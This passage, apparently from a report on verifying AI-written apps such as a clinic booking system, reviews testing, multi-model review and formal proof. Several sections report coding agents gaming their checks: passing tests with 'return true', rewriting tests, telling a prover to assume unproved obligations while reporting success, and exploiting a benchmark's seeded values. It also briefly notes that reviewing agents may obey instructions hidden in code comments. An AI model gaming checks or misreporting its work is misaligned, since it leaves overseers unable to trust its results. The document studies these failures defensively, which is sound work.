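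Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometric mistake, which appeared in all three languages. The task asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger.

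Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and voting easily removes an outlier like that. The worst groups of three still failed 419 tests, because two members were wrong together and outvoted the third. Both experiments tested programs written by agents or people, not reviews of programs, but reviewers can also be wrong together. An agent that would make a particular mistake when writing code is likely to think the same mistake is correct when reviewing code.

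Models can often recognise security flaws that they failed to avoid when writing code. *Broken by Default* (2026) had models review 89 pieces of their own code that a solver had proved vulnerable. They identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable and missed the other 19. However, the test contained no safe code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. OX Security reports that app builders ran their own security scans on code they had generated and passed it, although it contained basic cross-site scripting. OX sells competing checks, but it is right that a builder shouldn't be the only one to approve its own work.

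Having a different model review code from the one that wrote it seems to help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work generated by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The two models still tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, so if their misses were independent, they would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65.

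The advantage may come partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone did almost as well as the mixed pair. That small difference could be chance. On the code, though, Claude's reviews scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's. Song also lists serious weaknesses in the data. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, nobody checked its matches by hand, and there is no original output for the Claude reviews. The experiment is only weak evidence for using two different models, but doing so costs little.

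Using better models won't necessarily make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer, or share a basic design. Song reports that on one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Most of these questions were multiple-choice, so the figure doesn't directly estimate the share of vulnerabilities that two reviewers will both miss.

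*The End of Code Review* acknowledges that the agents writing and reviewing code may have the same blind spots. To reduce wrong approvals, it proposes requiring agreement among several agents with different models and instructions, and training reviewing agents to say when they don't know. Requiring agreement reduces missed flaws only to the extent that the agents differ, and it adds false alarms because any one agent can hold up the program. The paper also acknowledges that reviewing agents, unlike human reviewers, may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the code, for example in a comment, and approve the program.

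Reviewers miss some flaws because of the requirement gap, and no choice of model can fix that. If nobody has written down who may see the reason for a patient's visit, a Claude reviewer and a GPT reviewer may both approve the wrong access rule. A receptionist who knows the clinic's habits might spot the problem in a minute without reading any code.

### A healthcare platform that agents built and checked

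Ferris and Bonilla studied a real case that resembles the clinic's. A woman without formal training in software engineering ran the development of a healthcare practice's platform for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. She couldn't have written or reviewed the code, and AI agents did both. The researchers interviewed her twice in the summer of 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

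Her process was far more careful than the clinic's. She approved each plan before an agent carried it out. The change then had to pass the project's tests, and a second agent that hadn't seen the development conversation reviewed it. Next she tried the change in staging, a private copy of the platform, and decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to real patients' data. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing them one another's replies. She also sometimes had new agents audit larger parts of the system.

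This produced a respectable set of checks. When the researchers compared them with 84 items from established security lists and US health-privacy rules, which nobody had consulted in building the checks, 69 (82%) were already covered. That leaves 15 gaps, and the existence of a check doesn't show that it works. Several didn't:

- Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed at the end.
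- One audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.
- One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 40 of 50 checks run and all 40 pass, such a report shows 100%.
- One monitor mistook a long but legitimate task for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work.

In the first three cases, the operator saw a reassuring signal that meant less than it seemed to. She could fairly easily judge anything she could try in staging, such as whether a page worked. The misleading signals concerned things she couldn't see directly, which include most security properties. More reviewing agents gave her more reports, and she had to judge how far to trust each one. The agents that built the platform and those that routinely reviewed it all used Claude models, so they may also have shared blind spots.

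The study covers one person's project and doesn't establish that the platform was secure or that her process prevented more flaws than a simpler one would have. It is useful because it shows how checks fail when nobody can read the code behind them. For each check, the owner needs to know whether it measures the outcome that matters and whether it ran. Missing results have to be recorded as missing, and a check that might be wrong shouldn't be able to change a running system.

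The operator also tested her checks without reading code. "I don't trust a test just because it passes", she told the researchers. Before relying on a test, she had the failure it was supposed to catch recreated and confirmed that the test failed. The clinic's manager could test a reviewing agent the same way, by having another agent remove the ownership check from a copy of the app and seeing whether the reviewer reports that it is missing.

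## Testing each program against its user's request

Before publishing the clinic's app, the manager tested it with one pretend booking. An agent could write a program that makes ten thousand overnight at little cost, but deciding whether each result is right is difficult. For example, a patient might cancel an hour before the appointment. The manager's request doesn't cover late cancellations, so nobody can tell from the request alone whether the app should accept the cancellation or tell the patient to telephone.

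Software engineers call this the oracle problem. A test oracle is whatever distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. They compare an oracle's verdict D on a test run *a* with the verdict G of an imaginary judge who is always right:

sound: D(a) ⟹ G(a)

complete: G(a) ⟹ D(a)

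A test oracle decides whether a program's behaviour is acceptable. It is sound if it never accepts unacceptable behaviour and complete if it never rejects acceptable behaviour, but in general no oracle can be both. Without a written specification, testers have to ask someone who knows what people expect of the program, and for per-user software the user may be the only such person.

### Where the expected answers come from

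An agent that writes an app can also write its tests, but the easiest place to find the expected answers is the code itself, so the tests can end up enforcing the code's faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured this risk by planting faults in 145 past changes to three scientific Python projects, using only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. This is partly because the study followed the common practice of having the model revise each test until it passed on the current code.

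Suppose the clinic's app lets any signed-in patient open any appointment, and the agent writes a test that passes only if they can. If someone later adds the missing ownership check, the test fails, and an agent told to make all tests pass might remove the check.

The expected answers can instead come from the request, but a short request isn't enough. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), Claude models wrote small functions from brief descriptions, and 30 of 48 first drafts had a bug. Another model then wrote tests without seeing the code.

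| What the model writing the tests received | Buggy drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The short description | 0 |
| The short description, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The short description and a reminder to try invalid and unusual inputs | 18 |
| The full requirements as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full requirements as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

Missing requirements also caused false alarms. On three trickier tasks, the tests written from the short description and the reminder wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks. For example, the model invented a rule that zero must produce an error when testing a function that turned positive numbers into spreadsheet column names. Tests written from the requirements raised no false alarms.

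The functions were tiny, and the researchers had chosen tasks with hidden edge cases. Still, the gap remained when they judged correctness against published software libraries. In one such set, tests based on the requirements caught 90% of the bugs, while the other tests caught 40%. The benefit depends on how complete the requirements are. When the researchers deleted the rules about invalid input, the tests caught 6 drafts instead of 30.

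The clinic's manager could therefore have an agent turn the request into a list of plain rules, and correct the list before anyone writes a test. The manager would still need to read the list carefully, because a model has no access to wishes the clinic hasn't stated. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that deriving expected answers from a plain-language description helps but doesn't remove the need for human checks.

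### Aladdin: finding and trying the requested function

Wang and colleagues designed the testing system Aladdin for a vendor that compiles a separate mobile app for each customer. Aladdin takes the customer's request and the finished app, operates the app through its screen, and passes or rejects it.

In the researchers' example, a user of a notes app wants it in Bengali. Aladdin first has to find the right screen. A language model rates each promising button from 0.2 to 1 for how likely it is to lead to the requested function, and Aladdin scores a path of d buttons by the geometric mean of their ratings:

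path score = (γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_d)^(1/d)

From the home page, Aladdin opens "Setting" (0.8) and then "App" (0.8), where the best remaining button is "Options" (0.2). Continuing to "Options" would give this path a score of (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2)^(1/3), or about 0.50. The path from "Setting" to "Appearance" (0.6) would score √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.69, so Aladdin goes back, opens "Appearance" and finds the language setting.

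Next, Aladdin writes and runs a short script that presses "Language", scrolls until it finds Bengali and selects it. If Bengali isn't there, the app fails the test. Finally, Aladdin compares the app before and after the selection and writes checks for the expected difference. Here, it checks that Bengali is the selected language and that two labels on the settings page are now in Bengali.

To build a benchmark, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 user comments from Google Play and kept 34 requests that were concrete enough to carry out. They matched these to six open-source Android apps, including a browser, a camera and a news reader, and prepared 80 correct versions and 64 faulty ones. The faulty versions install and run but don't do what the user asked.

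| | Aladdin passed | Aladdin rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct versions | 65 | 15 |
| 64 faulty versions | 7 | 57 |

Aladdin passed 81.2% of the correct versions and rejected 89.1% of the faulty ones (its specificity). Of the versions it passed, 90.3% were correct (its precision).

The precision would depend on the quality of the vendor's coding agent. Suppose the agent gets 900 of 1,000 requests right. At the benchmark's error rates, Aladdin would pass about 731 good versions and 11 faulty ones, so only 1.5% of the apps that customers received would be faulty. But it would also reject 169 good versions and 89 faulty ones, and the vendor would need another way to tell them apart.

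Aladdin makes most of its mistakes when judging results. When Wang and colleagues tested the phases separately, Aladdin caught 32 of the 33 versions in which the function couldn't be activated, but only 18 of the 25 (72%) in which it ran and gave the wrong result. The benchmark also excludes vague requests, which real customers will make.

A test takes about four minutes. At that speed, fewer than 500 copies of Aladdin running around the clock could test 170,000 programs a day, roughly the number that Lovable's users start.

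Aladdin checks only whether the requested function works. Wang and colleagues list security testing as an open challenge, along with regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken anything else. A vendor already has regression tests for its shared release, but some will fail on a variant because the user asked for different behavior. If a ColorNote user asks for a confirmation window before deletion, a test that presses "delete" and checks that the note disappears at once will fail. Someone then has to decide whether the agent broke the app or made the change the user requested.

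### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can reach a company's systems, banned human review of its agents' code and relies on testing instead. Delinea (2026), another security company, announced in March that it had completed its purchase of StrongDM. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how a three-person team, which McCarthy co-founded in July 2025, builds programs that no human writes or reviews.

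The team soon found ordinary tests inadequate. The agents discovered that they could pass narrowly written tests with `return true`, a line of code that makes a function return "true" for any input. In the clinic's app, a function that decides who may cancel an appointment could always return "true" and pass a test in which the rightful patient cancels, but it would also let everyone else cancel. Agents could also rewrite a test stored alongside the code.

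The team therefore switched to scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them where the coding agents couldn't see them. Simulated users act out the scenarios, and a language model can judge the results. In place of pass or fail, the team calculates a satisfaction score:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user ÷ all runs observed

The agents also built working copies of the outside services the software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. The real services limit how many requests a customer may send, whereas the copies can handle thousands of scenarios an hour and imitate dangerous failures. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team compares each copy with the live service until it finds no more differences. A copied text-message service would let the clinic's app send ten thousand test reminders without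 any reaching patients. If the real service later changed, though, the copy would no longer match it, creating a model gap, and the tests would still pass.

McCarthy's case rests partly on better models. He writes that long runs by coding agents have tended to improve a program since a Claude update in October 2024, whereas earlier models accumulated mistakes until the program collapsed. The team also thinks that good evidence is worth more than reading code. navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), by one of its members, recommends that every bug fix come with a test that failed before the change and passed after it, and insists that the coding agent have no access to the tests. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), who saw a demonstration in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very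 effective.

Scenarios would also suit the clinic because the manager can read and check them without technical knowledge. One scenario might be, "A patient moves Tuesday's appointment to Thursday, and reception sees Tuesday free again."

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the judge is the same kind of technology as the programmer, so both may have the same blind spots. The essay also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hiding the scenarios reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. StrongDM's *The Principles* says the agents keep working until the hidden scenarios pass. Over many rounds, they can fit the program to those scenarios even without seeing them. A separate set of scenarios, run only once just before release, would be a fairer test.

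The Stanford essay also points out that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. For security, an average is the wrong measure at any threshold. If 997 of 1,000 runs of the clinic's app go well and a patient sees a stranger's appointment in the other three, the app scores 99.7%, but even one such failure should block its release.

McCarthy gives no figures for defects or security flaws, and other teams report mixed results. Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) reports 931 merged changes in November and only four urgent fixes to the live product, one of them for a defect. That low count is better evidence about faults that users notice than about missing access checks. The team's layers of automatic checks cost more than its AI. By contrast, *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026) describes how Dex Horthy, a co-founder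 of the company HumanLayer, ran an automated factory for about four months without anyone reading the code. It failed badly enough to need painstaking manual debugging.

Willison was surprised to see unreviewed code in security software in particular. He also worried about the cost, because McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. The clinic could not afford that, but an app builder could share the scenarios and copied services among thousands of customers with similar needs.

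### Why working functions can still be insecure

One example, such as a patient cancelling an appointment and seeing it disappear, is enough to show that a function can work. A security rule, such as one that no patient may cancel another's appointment, must hold for every user, route and message. One failed attack is therefore little evidence that the rule holds, because a different attack might succeed.

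Aladdin also tests the app by pressing what is on the screen, as an honest customer would. If the clinic's agent only hid the cancel button from other patients, no sequence of taps would expose the flaw. This is one reason so much code in security benchmarks works but is still vulnerable. StrongDM mentions adversarial use among the things it can feed to its agents, but a scenario tests for an attack only if someone thinks to include it.

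### Security tests that fit many programs

Many security tests don't depend on what a program is for, so they are easier to reuse than functional tests. A booking app and a recipe app do different things, but neither should run code that a stranger types into a form. An app builder can write a test for this once and run it on every variant. When a flaw is discovered in one customer's app, the builder can add a test for it and run that test on every customer's app.

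An attack test tries a known attack and looks for its effect. To test for cross-site scripting, a testing program types a harmless piece of code into every text box, including the clinic's "reason for visit" box. It then signs in as a receptionist, opens the day's list and checks whether the code ran. Other attack tests try wrong passwords or upload a file whose name points outside the permitted folder.

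Fuzzing feeds a program large amounts of malformed input, such as an appointment on 31 February, a name a million characters long or half a referral letter. Nobody has to work out the correct response to each input, because a crash is a fault in almost any program. Barr and colleagues call this kind of test an implicit oracle. Fuzzing could reveal that one strange date takes down the clinic's booking page for everybody. It wouldn't find the missing ownership check, because the server processes a stranger's cancellation without crashing.

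A tester can find that flaw by comparing two runs. Even if nobody knows the right answer to either request, the two answers may have to be related in a known way. For example, a search for May's appointments should never return more results than a search for the whole year. Barr and colleagues describe this approach as metamorphic testing. It also works for the rule "no user may read another's records", since the same request from two patients should not return the same record.

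### Two patients and one appointment

To apply this rule to the clinic's app, the tester makes a private copy with no real patients and creates accounts for patient A and patient B. Patient A books an appointment and gives "violet umbrella 7141" as the reason for the visit, a phrase that should appear nowhere else. The app gives the appointment a number, such as 1042. The tester then sends the same requests from different accounts and compares the app's responses with what each person should be able to do.

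| Who sends the request | Read appointment 1042 | Cancel appointment 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Yes | Yes |
| Patient B | No | No |
| Someone who hasn't signed in | No | No |
| Receptionist | Yes, without the reason for the visit | The clinic decides |
| Doctor | Yes | The clinic decides |

The first three rows work for almost any app with private records. The last two depend on the clinic's own rules.

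The tester first checks that patient A can read the appointment. If A can't, B's failure to read it wouldn't show that access is restricted, because the server may be failing for everyone. The tester then repeats the request as patient B and searches the whole reply for the appointment's marker text, "violet umbrella 7141", because a page can show an error message even when the data behind it contains the record. The tester also searches every list, search result and export that patient B can download, which would reveal an appointments table left open to other patients.

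To test cancellation, the tester sends a request as patient B to cancel patient A's appointment, then signs in as patient A to see whether the appointment still exists. The server's reply isn't enough, because faulty code could delete the appointment and then report an error. The tester cancels the appointment as patient A last, because the other tests need it to exist.

A computer can do all of this quickly. An app with 20 routes and five kinds of sender needs about 100 requests. Adapting the test to a new app mainly means finding the routes and learning how to create a record. A functional test like Aladdin's can help if the tester records the messages the app sends while patient A uses it, then replays them as patient B. The recording misses routes that no screen uses any more, such as the eleven old routes left open in one audited application, so the tester should also get a list of routes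 from the server's code.

The coding agent should know the rule but have no access to the test. Otherwise it might pass the test by blocking the phrase "violet umbrella 7141" while leaving the records open.

Some test failures will be false alarms. If the clinic offers family accounts, a parent may be allowed to read a child's appointment, and the test will report a violation until someone adds this exception. The clinic and its patients should decide whether the exception applies to a sixteen-year-old's appointment.

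The test can also pass an app that breaks the rule. Suppose the agent wrote an ownership check that compares surnames instead of account numbers. If the test accounts are named Adams and Brown, neither can see the other's appointments and the app passes, but any two patients named Smith can see each other's. Adding a test account with a matching surname would expose the mistake, but someone would have to think of it, and no set of test accounts can cover every pair of patients and every message they could send.

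## Machine-checked proof and what it cannot cover

Unlike a set of test accounts, a mathematical proof can cover every case. Deductive verification requires a program and a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. A checker accepts the program only if there is a valid proof that it meets the specification for every input the specification permits, including those nobody thought of.

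### Proving one rule of the clinic's app

A function's specification usually has a precondition, which must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. Suppose the clinic's app has a function that lets patients cancel appointments. It receives the patient's account *u* and an appointment number *n*. A is the table of appointments before the function runs, and A′ is the table afterwards.

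Precondition: *u* is the account that is signed in, and no two appointments in A have the same number.

Postcondition:

1. For every appointment *a* in A, if *a* is not in A′, then owner(*a*) = *u*.
2. If appointment *n* is in A and belongs to *u*, it is not in A′.

The first line means that patients can delete only their own appointments. The second is needed because a function that did nothing would satisfy the first.

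Suppose the agent writes this program:

1. Find an appointment *a* with number *n*. If there is none, stop.
2. If owner(*a*) is not *u*, stop.
3. Delete every appointment with number *n*.

The checker turns the program and its specification into proof obligations, which are logical statements that must all be true. For the first line of the postcondition, it checks each way the program can end. If the program stops at step 1 or 2, it has deleted nothing, so the line holds. If it reaches step 3, *a* belongs to *u*, because otherwise step 2 would have stopped the program. The precondition guarantees that no other appointment has the number *n*, so step 3 deletes only *a*. This argument covers every patient, number and possible table.

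If the agent leaves out step 2, nothing in the program implies that *a* belongs to *u*, and the proof fails. Many checkers then produce a counterexample, such as patient B cancelling patient A's appointment. The proof also fails if the agent compares surnames instead of accounts, a mistake that tests using sample accounts can miss.

The code that calls the function must satisfy the precondition. If the server copies *u* from the browser's message instead of looking up who is signed in, an attacker can put anyone's account in that message, and the proof no longer protects the appointments. In a fully verified program, the checker would require a proof of the precondition wherever the function is called.

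Some tools, including Dafny, Verus and SPARK, pass proof obligations to automatic solvers. In others, such as Lean and Rocq, a person or an agent writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists several independently written kernels, so anyone who distrusts one can recheck a proof with another.

### Security software that agents wrote and verified

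Proofs like this used to be too expensive for most software because experts had to write them. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes how AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software in SPARK, a form of the Ada programming language designed for proof. It includes encryption, software for virtual private networks, a secure messaging client and an authority that issues digital certificates. The collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, all of them proved. (A person wrote the code behind about a tenth of the obligations.)

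The agent wrote the specification, the code and the tests, ran SPARK's prover and used its error messages to make repairs. A human supervisor chose between the agent's proposals and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs.

Assurance varies a lot within the collection. For the hash functions, the AES cipher and one method of exchanging keys, the agents proved that the code computes what a mathematical model prescribes. For most of the rest, including every encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, they proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. None of the communication protocols has a proof that it is secure. If the clinic's app were proved free of run-time errors, its booking page would never crash, but it could still display everyone's appointments.

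Philipp reports, from a single comparison, that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable verification by hand. For the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a similar implementation and proof. The agents needed about six hours of supervision, a factor of 40. Counting the time for review and for preparing the agents' instructions lowers the factor to about 20. Both versions had only the weaker proof, so the figure doesn't measure how much labor agents save on a full proof of correctness. AI fees for FrodoKEM and two other projects totaled about €150.

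Some defects remained after the proofs. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent wrote an encoder that always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The encoder met every proof obligation and passed the official tests for that size, but failed the tests for the larger ones. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. "Incomplete" may be more accurate than "wrong", since the agents had proved only that FrodoKEM has no run-time errors.

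The second defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both sides of a connection calculate secret keys from the same inputs, and the agent put two of those inputs in the wrong order. Every proof obligation passed. When the researcher tried the program with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. If the same agent had written both sides, they might have used the same wrong order, and nobody would have noticed the error.

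The agent also got around the checks. When it couldn't prove some obligations for another encryption scheme, it told the prover to assume they were true and reported success. Human review caught this, and the supervisor banned the practice in the agent's instructions. The agent then excluded many pieces of code from proof. The supervisor couldn't ban all exclusions, because some code, such as code that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

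Official test values and independent implementations caught the first two defects. The clinic's app has neither, because no standard defines what this clinic's booking system should do.

### Results in Dafny, Lean and Verus

Agents have become much better at writing verified code within about a year. The vericoding benchmark came out in 2025 with more than 12,000 problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the pass rate in Lean was only 27% at the time. Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues reported in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (May 2026) that they had solved 176 of 189 tasks in VERINA, a different Lean benchmark on which the previous best was 38.

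The system builds the program and its proof together in small steps. The checker tests each partial version, so the agents can abandon a bad design before building the whole program. Its hardest test was seven specifications for distributed key-value stores, which are databases that keep copies of simple records on several machines. The system completed all seven, averaging 6.9 hours and $106 each, while Codex and Claude Code, working alone, completed two each. An earlier proof of such a store had taken nine to twelve months of expert work. But people still wrote the specifications, and an expert spent a few days on six of them.

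Larger projects are more difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects and 90 minutes for each. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The difference matters because a program may violate the one specification left unproved. Newer models would probably complete more projects. The agents' attempts also exposed errors in specifications that the researchers had already reviewed by hand, so trying to prove a specification can help people correct it.

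A high verification rate can hide specifications with almost no content. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reran an existing method for generating Dafny programs with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of short tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of those had any postcondition. For the others, Dafny checked basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops. The method's example had no postcondition, so the result reflects the instructions more than the model's ability.

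The researchers' own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of zero or more. A program that always returns 0 therefore passes verification, even though 0 is the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

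An agent can also leave part of the proof unfinished. Agarwal and colleagues ran their system three times on each of the seven stores, with a script that rejected incomplete and trivial proofs, and 20 of the 21 runs produced a genuine proof. Without the script, only seven runs did, while nine had unproved assumptions and five proved nothing of substance. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes similar defences. Its system accepts a proof only if the agent hasn't changed the original statement or added new axioms, which are statements the checker accepts without proof. A language model then looks for proofs that only appear to establish the statement.

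The checker itself can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a Lean function for cutting up text whose compiled code gave a different result from its logical definition. The security company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof included an extra one that assumes the compiler's results are correct, so anyone who allowed only the standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

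Other problems are outside the proof altogether. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attack on a compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The program's main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. A Claude agent fuzzed the program with more than 105 million inputs and found no memory flaws in the Lean code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. It also found that a malicious 156-byte file could crash the archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

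### Why a proof leaves two gaps

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) argues that some of these failures would remain even with a perfect checker. It describes an agent that revises a program P until an evaluator E accepts it. E compares P with the written requirements R under a model M of the conditions in which P will run.

An evaluation gap exists when the evaluation E accepts a program that breaks the requirement R under conditions included in the model M. Tests usually leave this gap because they try only some of the possible inputs. A machine-checked proof closes it if the checker works correctly. But the proof takes R and M as given, so it can't rule out a requirement gap, where R differs from what people want, or a model gap, where M differs from the world.

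Krentsel and colleagues think nobody can certify that the requirement gap is closed, because people can't write down everything they want. People often recognise bad behaviour when they see it but can't state the general rule beforehand. They also change their minds as they use a program. For example, a company may not realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent has processed one. People could never finish judging every possible behaviour in advance. A program that predicts their judgments could match all their past decisions and still be wrong about a new case.

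According to the model gap argument, nobody can use reasoning within M to find out what M leaves out. A more detailed description of the world is still a model, so it has the same problem. Testing in the real world helps, but some conditions, such as a major outage, are too costly or dangerous to test, and others don't exist yet. For example, the clinic might put a shared computer at the front desk a month after the proof is finished.

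The researchers allow an exception for closed problems. For example, an 8-bit adder is a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255 and must output (x + y) mod 256. There are only 65,536 pairs of inputs, and the formula defines exactly the output people want for each, so both gaps can be closed for this property. Checking whether the circuit overheats would require new requirements and a new model.

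### The database that didn't store its users' values

Krentsel and colleagues' main example is a key-value store from *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). Agents had to build the fastest possible store for a particular workload. After about 12 rounds without progress, the store's speed suddenly rose about sixfold. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random number generator in the part that reads values.

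The benchmark generated each value from its key and a 16-byte seed. The agent had noticed this, so its program stored only the seed and recalculated each value on request. Every value was correct and every test passed, but the program would have been useless for real customers, whose data can't be recalculated from a seed.

Krentsel and colleagues attribute this to both gaps. They say the requirements didn't state that the store had to keep whatever values users supplied, and the benchmark's values were more predictable than real ones. The first claim is doubtful, because in the sample specification that Liu and colleagues print, reading a key must return the value from the "last Upsert", meaning the last one written. The workload description specifies that values are 100 bytes long, but not that they are predictable.

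If the agents had a similar specification, its requirements already ruled out the trick of keeping only the seed. A 16-byte seed has 2¹²⁸ possible values and a 100-byte value has 2⁸⁰⁰, so a program that keeps only the seed can't return every value correctly. An attempt to prove the program correct for all possible values would have failed. By the researchers' definitions, this looks mostly like an evaluation gap, which proof can close. It would be a model gap if somebody had written the benchmark's way of generating values into M.

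Another of their examples supports the argument better. An optimiser had to balance work among the "experts" in a language model, which are parts that each handle some of the input. It improved its score by sending no work to some of them. The written objective permitted this, so even a perfect proof that the optimiser met the objective would not have ruled it out.

The general argument holds even though the example is weak. But it applies equally to tests and reviews, which also depend on somebody's idea of what the program should do and where it will run, so it is no reason to prefer them to proof. It also doesn't show how large the gaps are for a particular rule. Nobody could completely specify a good booking app, but the rule that patients may read only their own appointments is much easier to state, although someone still has to decide whether parents may read their children's.

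### What a platform can prove for everyone

The clinic's manager couldn't write the postcondition for cancelling an appointment, or notice that its second line was missing. Microsoft Research (2026) calls vibe coding the purest case of an "intent gap", because the user wants something but never inspects the program. Having an agent write the specification doesn't solve this, since the manager can't judge whether the specification is right either.

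One remedy is to translate the specification back into English. *New open tool* describes claimcheck, in which a language model that has not seen the original requirement explains what the agent has proved. The tool then compares the explanation with the requirement and flags differences. This could reveal that the agent proved the wrong rule, but it could not detect a rule the manager never mentioned.

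In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves access rules before an agent writes the policy that enforces them. The system splits the requirements into small rules and shows each one in plain English beside the sentence it came from. From the approved rules, the system calculates which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. A checker then compares the policy with these limits for every possible request.

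AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as a reference policy in 178 of 200 test cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar returned a policy in 197 cases, so 19 policies passed every check against the approved rules but still differed from the reference. Some of the requirements may have been ambiguous, but these 19 cases show how often a verified policy can be wrong when the rules it was checked against are slightly off.

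In the researchers' example, a musician lets "band members" download an album. An agent could read this as anyone in any band, and no later check would reveal the mistake. Similarly, the clinic's rule that doctors may see the reason for a visit could mean every doctor or only the patient's own. The manager can say which is meant without knowing any logic, but somebody has to ask.

Many other rules apply to almost every program, so an app builder's engineers could state them once. For example, no account may read another account's records unless a sharing rule allows it, and no page may run text that a visitor has typed. The first rule is a good place to start because broken access control was the largest category of flaws in Deng and colleagues' audit. The engineers could prove it once for a fixed core that every clinic's app uses.

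*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon spent four years building a new version of the program that decides who may access what in its cloud, and verifying it with Dafny. Amazon's cloud calls this program a billion times a second. The engineers wanted the new version to behave like the old one, which gave them an unusually clear specification. But even a correct program will apply a customer's bad rule, so each customer still has to choose the right rules.

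At $106 each, the cost for one of Agarwal and colleagues' stores, proving 170,000 new projects a day from scratch would cost about $18 million a day. A booking app may be easier to prove than a distributed database, but at that scale a shared core is still attractive. The agent would then have to prove only that its own code reaches data through the core, and could deliver that proof with the app, as in proof-carrying code. Suitable tools are starting to appear. Midspiral offers an early version of LemmaScript, which uses Dafny or Lean to check annotated TypeScript, a common language for web apps. One of its case studies is a shared task list with an online database, which is fairly close to the clinic's app. The browser, the runtime and any unproved code would still need limits from outside.

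The platform can also choose what happens when the manager forgets a rule. If records are private by default and nobody has given reception access to the day's list, the receptionists will complain on the first morning. With open defaults, patients can read one another's visits for years without anyone at the clinic noticing. But private defaults work only if the agent responds to the complaints by adding the missing rule rather than sharing the list with everyone.

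## Limiting what a generated program can reach

Private defaults are one form of containment. Under containment, the platform assumes that every generated program has undiscovered flaws and limits the harm they can do. Krentsel and colleagues recommend treating agent-written software as possibly compromised even after it has passed its checks. The platform has to enforce the limits from outside the program, because an agent that omits an ownership check can just as easily omit a limit.

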